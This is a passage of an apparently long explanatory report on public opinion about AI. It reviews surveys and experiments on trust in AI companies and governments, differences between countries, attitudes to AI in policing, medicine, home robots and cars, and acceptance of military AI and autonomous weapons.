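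### What people think companies want

Trust depends partly on what people think those who control AI want, and many Americans evidently think AI companies have both good and bad motives. In a May 2026 survey of 2,064 American adults by CBS News (2026) and YouGov, 78% said that AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, and 78% said they were doing so to replace human workers. But 71% also thought the companies wanted scientific and medical advances, and 68% thought they wanted to make tasks easier for people. Respondents could say yes to every motive, so at least 49% must have said yes to both power and science (78 + 71 − 100).

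This makes it hard to predict how dangerous people would find a company's robot. Someone who thinks the company wants both power and medical progress might be relaxed about its robot in a hospital but suspicious of the same robot in a shopping centre.

The poll had no matching question about what governments want from AI. The closest figure comes from the Stevens survey, in which 74% thought governments were likely to misuse AI, the same share as for businesses. That is a judgement about conduct rather than motives, since a government could misuse AI through carelessness or with good intentions.

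Americans do not expect much protection from government either. Of the CBS News respondents, 32% thought US policy would make sure AI is used appropriately, and 67% thought it would not. Pew Research Center (2026) found similar results in a February survey of 5,119 adults. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies.

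Republicans and Democrats differed much more in their views of the government than in their views of AI companies. In the CBS News poll, 52% of Republicans expected government policy to ensure AI was used appropriately, compared with 20% of Democrats. But 75% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats thought AI companies wanted more power. The president was a Republican, so some respondents were probably judging the administration as much as the institution. If so, an election could change how much people trust a federal agency with AI, even if the agency kept the same staff and software.

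### Regulators and operators

One American conjoint experiment found no clear effect of who regulates an AI system, but this does not show that people are indifferent to who operates it. The regulator of a patrol robot might decide how long anyone may keep its footage and inspect the records once a year, while the operator decides whom the robot follows tonight. A tenant could reasonably care a lot about the operator and hardly at all about the regulator, especially if she expects any regulator to check only rarely.

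It also doesn't show that people see all regulators as alike. Given the party split, a federal regulator might reassure Republicans and worry Democrats, and the two effects could cancel out in the average. The choice of regulators also matters, because replacing one that people distrust with another they distrust about as much would change little.

People trust some regulators more than others when pollsters ask about them directly. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports a 2025 Pew survey in 25 countries. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

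*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) found that people's trust in various organisations did not predict whether they supported developing AI. This was surprising because research on genetically modified food had linked distrust of the food industry to opposition to its products. But the question about support concerned AI in general. A person who trusts universities and distrusts Facebook has no obvious answer unless she knows which of them will build the AI. She might still react strongly to a particular system once she learns who runs it.

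### Countries with high and low trust

Dreksler and colleagues reviewed mostly American and British research and found that people in those countries often have only low to moderate trust in either companies or governments to govern AI well. They warn against assuming the same is true elsewhere, and international surveys support this warning.

In spring 2025, the polling firm Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. On average, 54% did, according to Stanford HAI. Singapore had the highest reported figure at 81%, followed by Indonesia at 76%, while the United States had the lowest of all at 31%. If the shared-values account of trust is right, a government takeover of a company's robot should reassure many people in Singapore and worry many in the United States. This remains a prediction, because Ipsos asked about governments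 as regulators, and people may trust their government to restrain companies without trusting it to run patrol robots.

Factors other than trust in government may also explain part of the gap. Laughlin compares trust in ChatGPT, which the same American company controls in every country. Its net score in April 2026 was 54.8 in Indonesia and 18.0 in the United States, so Indonesians trusted an American product much more than Americans did. Indonesians may be more hopeful about AI in general, or more inclined to answer surveys favourably. People in some countries may also hesitate to criticise their government to a pollster, which would raise the government's score but not ChatGPT's.

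| Country | Trust own government to regulate AI (2025) | Net trust in ChatGPT (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | – |
| Indonesia | 76% | 54.8 |
| United States | 31% | 18.0 |

Higher trust doesn't always come with less fear of AI. Ipsos (2026) describes the United States as an outlier with low trust and high nervousness, and considers trust in government regulation one component of how nervous a country is about AI. But in India, net trust in ChatGPT is 72.5, among the highest anywhere, and nervousness about AI still rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country surveyed. National averages also can't show whether the people who trust their government are the ones who feel calm. For example, Indonesians might be less nervous than Americans because more of them expect AI to improve their lives, even if Indonesians who trust their government are just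 as nervous as those who don't. To find out, researchers would have to compare people within each country, ideally after telling them who controls the AI system.

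## Do people judge AI differently at home, in policing and in medicine?

Several surveys have compared people's views of AI uses such as police surveillance, surgery, self-driving cars and household robots, and their results differ on which use people like best. They also show that people can support one use more than another and still worry more about its safety.

### Five uses in one experiment

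*Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment with 1,008 Americans in October 2022, weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents read short descriptions of AI systems. Each named a use (cars, armed drones, general surgery, social media moderation or police surveillance), a level of autonomy (human control, control that could switch between human and machine, or full autonomy), a level of precision (correct 85%, 90% or 99% of the time) and a regulator (government agencies, private industry, or individual users and communities).

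That makes 135 possible combinations. Respondents rated how much they supported and trusted each system they saw, using five-point scales. The table shows the average effect of each feature, adjusted for respondents' age, gender, race, income, education and politics. Standard errors are in brackets, and an effect smaller than about twice its standard error is hard to tell from chance.

| Comparison | Effect on support | Effect on trust |
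|---|---|---|
| Police surveillance rather than cars | +0.155 (0.054) | +0.117 (0.053) |
| General surgery rather than cars | +0.080 (0.051) | +0.093 (0.052) |
| Armed drones rather than cars | +0.054 (0.054) | +0.039 (0.053) |
| Social media moderation rather than cars | −0.011 (0.053) | +0.012 (0.052) |
| Full autonomy rather than human control | −0.132 (0.042) | −0.117 (0.042) |
| Switchable control rather than human control | +0.024 (0.040) | +0.031 (0.040) |
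| 90% rather than 85% precision | +0.108 (0.039) | +0.074 (0.039) |
| 99% rather than 85% precision | +0.394 (0.040) | +0.374 (0.040) |
| Private industry rather than users as regulator | +0.015 (0.038) | +0.001 (0.039) |
| Government rather than users as regulator | +0.039 (0.041) | −0.004 (0.041) |

Precision mattered most. Raising it from 85% to 99% increased support about three times as much as full autonomy reduced it. If the effects add up, people would support a fully autonomous system that is right 99% of the time about 0.26 points more than a human-controlled one that is right 85% of the time. Outside an experiment, though, people rarely know a system's precision, and they may not believe the figure its maker gives them.

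In Kreps and colleagues' study, AI in police surveillance got clearly more support than AI in cars, but its lead over AI in surgery was only 0.075 points, which could easily be chance given standard errors of about 0.05. The effects are also small, although the paper describes a strong preference for AI in police surveillance. The gap between police surveillance and cars covers about 4% of the four-point range of the five-point scale, and all the varied features together explained only 2.4% of the variation in support.

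The researchers also claim that people prefer switchable control, where humans can override the system, to both full autonomy and full human control. Their figures support only the preference over full autonomy. Switchable control scored 0.156 points higher than full autonomy, but only 0.024 higher than full human control, with a standard error of 0.040. The true difference between switchable and full human control could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to +0.10.

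The results table labels switchable control "human-in-the-loop", but switchable control doesn't require a human to approve each action. A police robot that an officer can take over at any time may still follow a dozen people before anyone intervenes. The descriptions also defined human control as having no machine involvement at all, so it is hard to know what respondents who supported that kind of "AI" thought they were supporting.

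The regulator had no detectable effect. The experiment did not vary who operated the AI separately from what it was used for, because "police surveillance" combines the two. Police surveillance's higher score could reflect a good opinion of the police, a liking for surveillance or both.

### Support without trust

Average support exceeded average trust for all five uses. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the gap was largest for police surveillance (0.059) and smallest for social media moderation (0.045). Kreps and colleagues call this a "trust paradox", meaning people are willing to support AI they do not trust.

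A simpler explanation may be that people need more persuading to say they trust something than to say they support it. The gap between the two was about the same size everywhere, including for systems under full human control (0.052) and full autonomy (0.049). If distrust of machines caused the gap, it should have grown as the machines gained autonomy. Trust also wasn't especially low. Even the baseline case, a human-controlled car system with 85% precision, scored 3.10 for trust before adjustment, slightly above the midpoint of the scale.

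The researchers ran another experiment with the same respondents to find out why people might support AI they don't trust. They tested explanations such as fear of missing out, a belief that the benefits outweigh the risks, and confidence that safeguards will improve. But their analysis focused on people who had read about AI replacing human moderators on social media, and these people were less likely than a control group to express such beliefs. This helps explain why that use of AI was unpopular, but not why anyone would support a system they distrust.

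### Home robots and police cameras in Britain

Kreps and colleagues did not include household robots, but a British survey did. In *Self-driving cars or predictive policing*, Rodriguez reported that people in Britain were more scared of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI for predictive policing or diagnosing diseases.

The survey figures in the Royal Society's *Public views of machine learning* (2017) show a different pattern. The polling firm Ipsos MORI interviewed 978 people aged 15 and over in their homes in January and February 2016 for the Society, which is Britain's national academy of sciences. Interviewers asked whether the benefits of each use of machine learning outweighed its risks. The policing question was about facial recognition on security cameras. Predictive policing, which uses crime statistics to forecast where crimes will happen, came up only in separate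 workshops.

| Use | Benefits outweigh risks | About equal | Risks outweigh benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition to catch criminals | 61% | 18% | 15% |
| Analysing medical records to help diagnose patients | 40% | 23% | 30% |
| Robots that adapt to the home, for example to help care for older people | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Driverless vehicles | 27% | 22% | 45% |

For both home robots and medical diagnosis, the share of people who saw more benefit than risk was ten percentage points higher than the share who saw more risk. The gap was much larger for police cameras. Driverless vehicles were the only one of the four uses for which more people thought the risks outweighed the benefits than thought the reverse.

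Respondents weighed benefits against risks, so even the gap between home robots and police cameras does not show that people found the robots more frightening. Someone who thought a home robot was harmless but nearly useless might give it a worse score than a police camera they considered both dangerous and valuable. The wording also helped the police camera, because it mentioned catching criminals but not mistaken arrests.

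### What worries people about a robot at home?

Rodriguez quotes the Royal Society's researchers as finding that AI with a physical body seemed riskier because people feared physical harm. It is easier to picture a home robot dropping a pan of boiling water or knocking a child down the stairs than a facial recognition system making the same mistake in every city that uses it. Alison Powell of the London School of Economics told Rodriguez that companies often present new technologies as "personal", which makes it harder for people to see risks to society as a whole.

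Workshop participants also objected that people would lose human contact if robots were used in social care. Some thought it undignified for a robot to help an older person wash or use the toilet. Others asked whether a robot that was always there might be better than a hurried carer who came a few times a week. One participant in Birmingham, who was struggling without any help, said they would like a robot. Most could agree on robots that did routine chores and left carers more time to talk.

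These objections are largely about whether a robot is appropriate, so they can lower support without making robots seem more dangerous. The same applies to childcare. In a 2014 survey cited by the Royal Society, 81% of people in Britain supported robots in manufacturing, but only 18% favoured using them to care for the elderly and 14% to care for children. A parent might object because the robot could injure a child, or because they think children should grow up with people.

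The risk from a home robot is also less voluntary for a child than for the parent who buys it. The parent can switch the robot off or send it back, but a toddler can't do either, and a babysitter may not know how. Studies that ask only buyers would miss this difference. Researchers could describe the same robot in a home with and without a young child, and ask parents and babysitters as well as owners how dangerous it seems.

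A robot that moves around a home usually needs a camera or other sensors, which also record guests and cleaners who never agreed to it. In the workshops, participants worried about what would happen if household data reached someone with a different purpose. One imagined a woman being unable to get a liver transplant because her fridge had recorded that she always kept alcohol. The harm here comes from a hospital using information she had let the fridge collect for another reason, even though the fridge works properly. Most participants strongly disliked the idea of companies passing on their data, although some made an exception for universities and charities doing research.

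The owner may also share control with a stranger. If a home robot can't load a dishwasher by itself, its maker may let a remote employee look through the camera and steer it. The robot is then less autonomous than one that does the job alone, because a person chooses each movement. But the owner has less control over what happens in the kitchen, since the employee decides where the robot goes and the company chooses the employee.

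Reducing a home robot's autonomy could make people more worried if it means that a human operator can see through the robot's camera. The operator would probably reassure an owner who mainly fears a malfunction, but an owner who mainly fears being watched would probably prefer the robot to work alone, even if it makes more mistakes. Trust in the company would matter to both owners, and a guest would have even less say than the owner over who is looking through the camera.

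Kreps and colleagues' result on autonomy can't settle this, because respondents who read about human control may have imagined a driver or a surgeon they could see. A better test would keep the task and the error rate the same, but tell some respondents that the owner steers the home robot and others that a company employee steers it remotely.

A remote operator could also change whom people blame. When Ipsos MORI asked who should be responsible if machine learning goes wrong, the most common answer, at 32%, was the organisation that the operator and the machine work for. Another 20% chose the manufacturer, 10% the individual operator or user, and 3% the machine itself. If the robot's maker employs the remote operator, the organisation and the manufacturer are the same company. If the owner operates the robot, there may be no such organisation, and people who would have blamed one would have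 to choose between the owner and the manufacturer.

### Who expects the police to watch them?

People can see police surveillance as protection or as a threat, depending on whom they expect the police to watch. Horowitz and Kahn (2021) surveyed 690 American local officials in October 2020 for *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*. These officials could help decide whether local governments adopt AI, so they are closer to controlling it than most survey respondents are.

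Officials who supported using facial recognition and other forms of AI to watch criminal suspects outnumbered those who opposed it by 20 percentage points. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 27 points for general monitoring of the population for illegal behaviour, and by 32 points for using AI in decisions on prison sentences.

The 47-point difference between watching suspects and watching everyone fits the idea that people accept surveillance more readily when they expect it to affect someone else. Few officials would picture themselves as criminal suspects, but general monitoring would include them. They also opposed using AI to select and promote local officials, by 25 points, although they may have been protecting their jobs. Officials may instead have opposed general monitoring because they thought the police should have a reason to suspect someone before watching them, a principle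 that would apply even if the monitoring never affected them.

The wording of the British question about catching criminals may have raised support in the same way. If interviewers had said that the camera would scan the face of every passer-by, fewer than 61% might have thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Researchers could test this with the patrol robot by telling half the tenants that it records only people the police already suspect, and the other half that it records everyone who enters the building.

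Some people have more reason than others to expect the police to wrongly suspect them. Workshop participants in Britain thought predictive policing could help a police force with too few officers, but worried that it would stereotype individuals or groups. One might therefore expect members of heavily policed groups to support police AI less.

The American evidence on race is mixed. Kreps and colleagues found no significant racial difference in support or trust, and no strong sign that race changed people's views of particular uses. This surprised them, because earlier research had found that Black Americans distrust facial recognition more. They suggest that people may distrust algorithms less than they distrust human judgement in policing, but call for more research. Their main analysis compared white respondents with everyone else, so it could have hidden differences between Black, Hispanic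 and Asian Americans.

Party differences depended on how AI would be used. Among the local officials, Republicans were more likely to support facial recognition for suspects, while Democrats were more likely to support AI for organ transplant lists and emergency calls. Officials who put information gathering ahead of privacy were more supportive of nearly every use, and those concerned about biased algorithms were less supportive. A person's party may therefore be a better guide to which public services they want to strengthen than to their view of AI.

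Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. Kreps and colleagues write that people in Britain and Australia have been more sceptical than Americans about police AI, yet British respondents in 2016 preferred facial recognition to every other use on the list. Horowitz and Kahn cite a Boston Consulting Group survey of 14,000 internet users worldwide, in which opposition was highest for AI in criminal justice. That category can include sentencing, which the American officials disliked far more than watching suspects.

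In their review, Biały and colleagues report that people tend to be sceptical of AI when it seems to threaten civil liberties, for example in security or surveillance. The American conjoint experiment is an exception, because police surveillance was popular there. But Americans' trust in the police to use AI responsibly appears to have fallen sharply since 2024, so a repeat of the experiment today might find less support.

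### Helping doctors or replacing them

Participants in the British workshops saw more potential for AI in health care than in any other field they discussed. They could easily understand why a machine trained on thousands of tumours might recognise one that a doctor would miss. But they insisted that a human doctor should review the diagnosis, decide on the treatment and tell the patient. Many also doubted that a computer could diagnose mental illness. One participant with a mental health condition disagreed. She had seen three or four psychologists before she got a diagnosis, and she thought a computer would have been quicker.

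Some of the enthusiasm may have come from the example participants discussed. In a study at Stanford University, a computer measured 6,642 features of breast cancers and the tissue around them, and predicted patients' outcomes better than humans who looked at three features. Julia Powles, a researcher at Cornell, pointed out to Rodriguez that this was a striking success and had left participants confident that misdiagnosis would not occur. They might have been less keen if they had read about a system that missed tumours.

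Support for AI in medicine is weaker when the AI acts alone. Horowitz and Kahn cite a 2019 survey in which British patients supported algorithms that assist with surgery but opposed fully autonomous surgery. Biały and colleagues found more broadly that people favour AI more when it seems to add to human abilities, as in diagnosis, than when it seems to replace human judgement.

In *Adopting AI* (2023), Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues expected autonomous surgery to have more support than self-driving cars, because patients already hand control to a surgeon, whereas most drivers are used to being in control. They surveyed 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. On a four-point scale, support for surgery fell from 2.48 to 2.37 between the two surveys, while support for cars rose from 2.35 to 2.41, a change small enough to be chance. By 2020 the two had almost equal support, contrary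 to the prediction.

They found better evidence for their theory among people who used ride-hailing apps. In 2020, 63% of those who had used such apps a few times a year before the pandemic supported self-driving cars, compared with 42% of those who had never used them. The link remained after they adjusted for demographic differences and knowledge of AI. App users may already be comfortable letting someone else drive, though people who like trying new things might also be more open to both.

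Surgery separates choosing a risk from being able to stop it, two things that usually go together in research on risk. A patient can often refuse an operation but can't stop it once under anaesthetic. A passenger in a self-driving car may be able to take the wheel, while a pedestrian neither chose the car nor controls it. If choosing the risk matters most, patients should find autonomous surgery more acceptable than pedestrians find self-driving cars. If being able to intervene matters most, patients should find it less acceptable than passengers find the cars.

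The local officials supported self-driving cars more than autonomous surgery (averages of 3.14 and 2.96 on a five-point scale), but they worried more about the cars' safety. (The article labels the support scale the other way round, but treats higher scores as greater support throughout.) Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a crash worries people more because it can injure bystanders, while a failed operation harms only the patient. The officials may have seen enough benefit in the cars to support them anyway.

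Support didn't depend only on worry among the general public either. Between 2018 and 2020, support for autonomous surgery fell even though people became slightly less worried about its safety. Ranking uses of AI by support is therefore a poor way to judge how dangerous people think each one is.

People also support some systems more strongly than they are willing to use them. This was true of 39% of local officials for self-driving cars, while only 10% were more willing to ride in one than to support them. Horowitz and colleagues found a similar gap among the public for cars and surgery. Someone who supports a policy accepts a risk mostly on behalf of others, and may judge that risk differently when they would be the one in the car.

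### Why the order changes

The surveys agree on few comparisons between uses, partly because they measured different things.

| Survey | Measure | Police | Medicine | Cars | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Society, 2016 | Share seeing more benefit minus share seeing more risk | +46 (facial recognition) | +10 (diagnosis) | −18 | +10 |
| Horowitz and colleagues, 2018 | Average support, 1–4 | – | 2.48 (surgery) | 2.35 | – |
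| Horowitz and colleagues, 2020 | Average support, 1–4 | – | 2.37 (surgery) | 2.41 | – |
| Horowitz and Kahn, 2020 (officials) | Average support, 1–5; net support for police uses | +20 (suspects), −27 (everyone) | 2.96 (surgery) | 3.14 | – |
| Kreps and colleagues, 2022 | Support compared with cars, on a 1–5 scale | +0.155 (surveillance) | +0.080 (surgery) | 0 | – |

Medicine was well ahead of cars in Britain, slightly ahead among Americans in 2018 and slightly behind among American officials in 2020. But the British question was about a computer that helps with a diagnosis, while the American ones were about surgery. A broad label such as "medicine" or "policing" covers tasks that people judge very differently. Only the British survey included home robots, so we can't compare that result with the other surveys.

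Researchers could reduce this problem by keeping the task the same. A face-recognition camera could unlock a family's front door, look for suspects at a railway station, or confirm a patient's identity before an operation. If all three made mistakes equally often, differences in people's answers would have less to do with the technology. The differences could still reflect the consequences of a mistake, because being locked out for ten minutes is much less serious than being arrested or having the wrong operation.

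Even the same people can rank uses differently when the descriptions change. In the conjoint experiment, social media moderation had about as much support as cars. In the follow-up, Kreps and colleagues told respondents whether the AI would enhance or replace human judgement, and compared their answers with those of people who read only a general sentence about AI. This time moderation did worse than cars or drones, and AI that replaced human moderators had about 18% less support than AI in general.

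## When do people accept AI in war?

In the conjoint experiment by Kreps and colleagues, armed drones had about as much support as self-driving cars. Armies also use AI to read satellite images, plan evacuations and choose targets, but pollsters have mostly asked about autonomous weapons and found strong opposition. When Ipsos surveyed people in 28 countries in December 2020, 62% opposed such weapons, 21% supported them and 17% were unsure, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned the poll.

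Some countries were more divided. In an earlier poll of 26 countries, Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 50% of Indians supported the weapons and 37% opposed them, while Israelis split evenly at 41% each. Ipsos described weapons that would choose and attack targets by themselves, then asked how people felt about their use in war. Respondents had to imagine who or what the weapons would attack and how often they would hit the wrong target. Researchers who specified such details often found more acceptance.

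### Six military uses in nine countries

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people between late January and 2 March 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses involve lethal force and three do not. In each group, the AI's role grows from analysis to advice during combat to acting alone.

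| Use | US | UK | Germany | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.40 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.99 | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.36 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.85 | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.38 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.83 | 4.45 | 4.80 | 5.28 |
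| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.15 | 5.06 |

People in all nine countries rated the autonomous lethal system lowest. Autonomy also seemed to matter more when the AI could kill. The American average fell by 0.16 points between the second and third non-lethal uses, but by 0.52 between the second and third lethal uses. The German average fell by 0.19 and 0.65. But these pairs differ in purpose as well as autonomy, since an evacuation route helps people escape and a jamming drone helps an army fight. A conjoint experiment could have kept the purpose the same.

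Average support for the autonomous lethal system was above 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, in eight of the nine countries, though only slightly in some. In Britain it was just below, at 3.89. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge this, but elsewhere in the paper they give the midpoint as 3.5 and write that average support was above it for every use in every country. Many people also felt unable to judge. In France, 326 of the 1,000 respondents gave no rating for the system, and the averages leave such people out.

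Respondents seem to have accepted a specific use of AI that they rejected in principle. Americans averaged 6.05 out of 7 when asked how much they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, yet they gave 4.31 to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Some may have thought that a commander who switches the system on controls it. Others may have pictured the "units" as vehicles rather than people, or agreed with the principle because it sounded right.

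The researchers asked whether people judge military AI mainly by their view of AI in general, by a moral objection to machines that decide to kill, or by their attitude to military force. They measured overall support as the average rating of all six uses, then estimated how strongly each attitude was associated with it, adjusting for the other attitudes and for age, gender and education. Judging by the unstandardised results, each figure below is the difference in support, in points on the seven-point scale, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in the attitude.

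| Attitude | All six uses | Autonomous lethal system only |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing more benefit in AI | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| Seeing more risk in AI | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Objecting on principle to machines that decide to kill | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Perceived benefit was by far the strongest predictor of support for military AI, although the benefits were civilian ones, such as economic growth and better government planning. People more willing to use military force were also more supportive. Objecting to machines that decide to kill was almost unrelated to overall support, partly because most of the six uses leave that decision to a person. People who objected more strongly did give lower ratings to the one system that kills without a human decision. Someone can therefore strongly oppose autonomous weapons and still want the army to use AI on its satellite images.

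### Why might people who fear AI accept it in war?

Jungherr and colleagues found, contrary to their prediction, that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use. The researchers asked about the risks of job losses, losing control over our lives, the manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. They did not ask how dangerous each military system seemed, so the result doesn't show that people accept a weapon because they find it dangerous.

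One explanation is that people may fear AI but still think their own army would be foolish to go without it if AI is powerful and hostile states are developing it. Another is that a high risk score partly reflects how important someone thinks AI is. A person who expects AI to change everything may see both great dangers and great uses for it, including military ones. A third explanation is that people who know more about AI may be more aware of both its risks and its benefits.

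People who tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes could also contribute, because they would score high on risks, benefits and support alike. Ipsos removed 1,388 people for answering too fast or giving the same answer throughout, which should have reduced this problem but may not have eliminated it.

A cross-sectional survey, which questions each person only once, can't show which of these explanations is right because all of them predict the same positive link. An experiment could tell half the respondents that hostile states already have the system. If strategic thinking explains the link, this news should raise support most among people who fear AI and didn't already assume that rivals had the system. To test whether familiarity explains the link, researchers could measure what people know about AI and see whether the link shrinks when they compare people with equal knowledge.

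Other survey results give the strategic explanation only mixed support. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia less were more supportive of military AI, as one would expect if they wanted protection from it. But the link was small. Each point of distrust went with about 0.05 points more support, so someone with no trust in Russia would be only about 0.3 points more supportive than someone with complete trust. Trust in China had no clear link with support anywhere, including Taiwan. People who doubted that international rules keep the peace were less supportive of military AI, although they would seem to have more reason to want a strong army.

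### Mistakes matter more than the enemy

Respondents in these surveys could make their own assumptions about how accurate the weapons were. In *Algorithmic Aversion*, an American experiment from June 2022, researchers gave some of the 999 participants accuracy figures. Everyone read about a United Nations operation against Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria, in which a commander had to choose between two drones to strike a suspected training camp in a village. A human pilot would pick the target for one drone, and a computer program would do so for the other.

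Only 7% of participants who read nothing about the drones' error rates preferred the autonomous one. The odds of preferring it were about twice as high among participants who learned that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and about ten times as high again among those who learned that the autonomous drone was slightly less likely to do so.

Odds are the share who choose something divided by the share who don't. Odds of 7 to 93 correspond to 7%, so doubling them gives about 13%, and multiplying the doubled odds by ten gives about 61%. These percentages are approximate because the researchers also adjusted for characteristics such as age and politics. A much larger advantage in accuracy produced no detectable further rise. By the same rough calculation, about a third of participants would still have chosen the human pilot even though that put more civilians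 at risk.

The researchers asked another 300 Americans to estimate how likely each drone was to misidentify its target. The average guesses were about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. People who thought the autonomous drone was safer were more likely to prefer it. But those who thought the risks were about equal still tended to choose the human pilot, so fear of mistakes cannot be their only reason.

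*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025), however, reports three experiments with Americans in which a weapon's level of autonomy had little effect on trust in its reliability. The findings may differ partly because the 300 participants in the drone study estimated the risk of both drones, which would have drawn their attention to the difference between them.

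Zwald and colleagues also found that people blamed the drone's operator less for civilian deaths when the machine had more autonomy. This fits the idea that harm looks less deliberate when no person approved the action. However, *Algorithmic Aversion* found that support for the autonomous drone did not rise when participants were told that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. In a further survey, 57% of people thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred.

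Boko Haram is an unsympathetic enemy, and Americans might have been less willing to use an autonomous weapon against an ordinary army. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, tested this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what participants read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, the information about risk affected people similarly in all four countries, while the type of enemy had no significant effect. So the earlier American findings probably don't depend on the enemy being a terrorist group. But both enemies were aggressors, so we can't tell from this result how people would react if their own country had started the war.

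Chinese participants were more supportive than those in the other three countries. China also had the highest overall average in the nine-country survey (5.39), but Jungherr and colleagues' tests suggest that averages across all six uses are not strictly comparable between countries. Some respondents may also have hesitated to criticise their own state, as with trust in government.

### Attack, defence and the other side's weapons

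The autonomous lethal system in the nine-country survey was a defence system on a battlefield, while the drone in Nigeria attacked a village. People may well accept the defence system more readily. Soldiers who advance on a defended position know they may come under fire, and their commanders can call off the advance. Villagers near a suspected training camp have not chosen the risk and may not know about it.

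The two studies can't show how large this difference is. In one, people gave a rating out of seven, and in the other they chose between an autonomous drone and a human pilot, so a low score in the second may only mean that people preferred the pilot. Jungherr and colleagues expect that people would have raised the moral objection more strongly if asked about an offensive weapon, but they didn't test this. Researchers could test it by describing the same autonomous gun as either protecting a base or advancing with an attacking force, while keeping the error rate and the number of civilians nearby the same.

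The word "defence" can also make a system sound safer than it is. *Algorithmic Aversion* mentions several incidents in which the Patriot, an American missile defence system, mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. The Israeli Harpy, by contrast, is an attack weapon that dives onto enemy radars with no human input after launch. It targets equipment, though it could kill anyone operating the radar. Some people who object to machines that hunt humans might accept a Harpy more readily than a defensive gun that fires at soldiers.

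Military advantage also affects support for AI in war. *Algorithmic Aversion* reports that in an experiment in Horowitz's *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), opposition to autonomous weapons weakened substantially when they were more useful to the military than the alternatives. Jungherr and colleagues cite other research that links a sense of competition with hostile states to greater support for military AI. Neither finding means people would approve of every weapon an enemy has. A person might want an autonomous system that shoots down an enemy's drones but reject one that searches a city for enemy soldiers, even if the enemy has both.

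### Officers, cadets and civilians

Military officers may one day have to work with these systems, and some will decide whether to use them. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at two American war colleges. He reported the survey for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. Each officer read nine descriptions of AI systems in a war against a major power, with features that varied at random, and rated how much they trusted each system.

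The officers trusted AI more when it was non-lethal, when humans supervised it and when it rarely misidentified targets. They also wanted it to spare civilians, protect their own troops and help the mission succeed. One officer would not trust a system that could cause more than 1,000 civilian casualties to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Ordinary citizens may weigh those lives differently, especially if they live near the fighting.

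The officers trusted AI less when it lacked oversight, even when they read that China or Russia was also adopting such systems. They had particular faith in international oversight. Kreps and colleagues did not include that option when they found no clear effect of who the regulator was. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) found that officers' trust in AI that advises commanders on strategy also rose with precision, human control and international supervision.

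In November 2023, Lushenko ran the experiment with nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with systems that made more mistakes, especially if those systems contributed most to the mission. Their youth may explain this, but so may their lack of command experience. Neither group was a representative sample of the American military.

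*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared how future officers and civilians used an AI's advice. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The comparison group was 702 civilians of similar age and education from an earlier survey. The cadets were less likely than the civilians to rely too much on the algorithm and less likely to reject its advice without good reason.

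Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference. But the civilians came from nine countries, and the cadets were volunteers who got a little course credit, so nationality or motivation could also explain it. Identifying targets is also much less stressful in a 12-minute survey than in combat. The researchers illustrate the danger of ignoring a machine with the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's computer system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it. Requiring a person to approve each attack therefore protects civilians only if that person makes good decisions.

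### The argument over machines that decide to kill

Opponents and defenders of autonomous weapons disagree partly about what the machines will be able to do, and partly about whether those abilities matter. In the 2000s Robert Sparrow, Noel Sharkey and Peter Asaro were among the first academics to argue against these weapons. According to E-International Relations' *The Peloponnesian War and Killer Robots*, they doubted that the weapons could follow the laws of war and thought the weapons threatened the empathy, mercy and wisdom soldiers need in combat. In 2009 they and others founded a committee that called for talks on limiting military robots.

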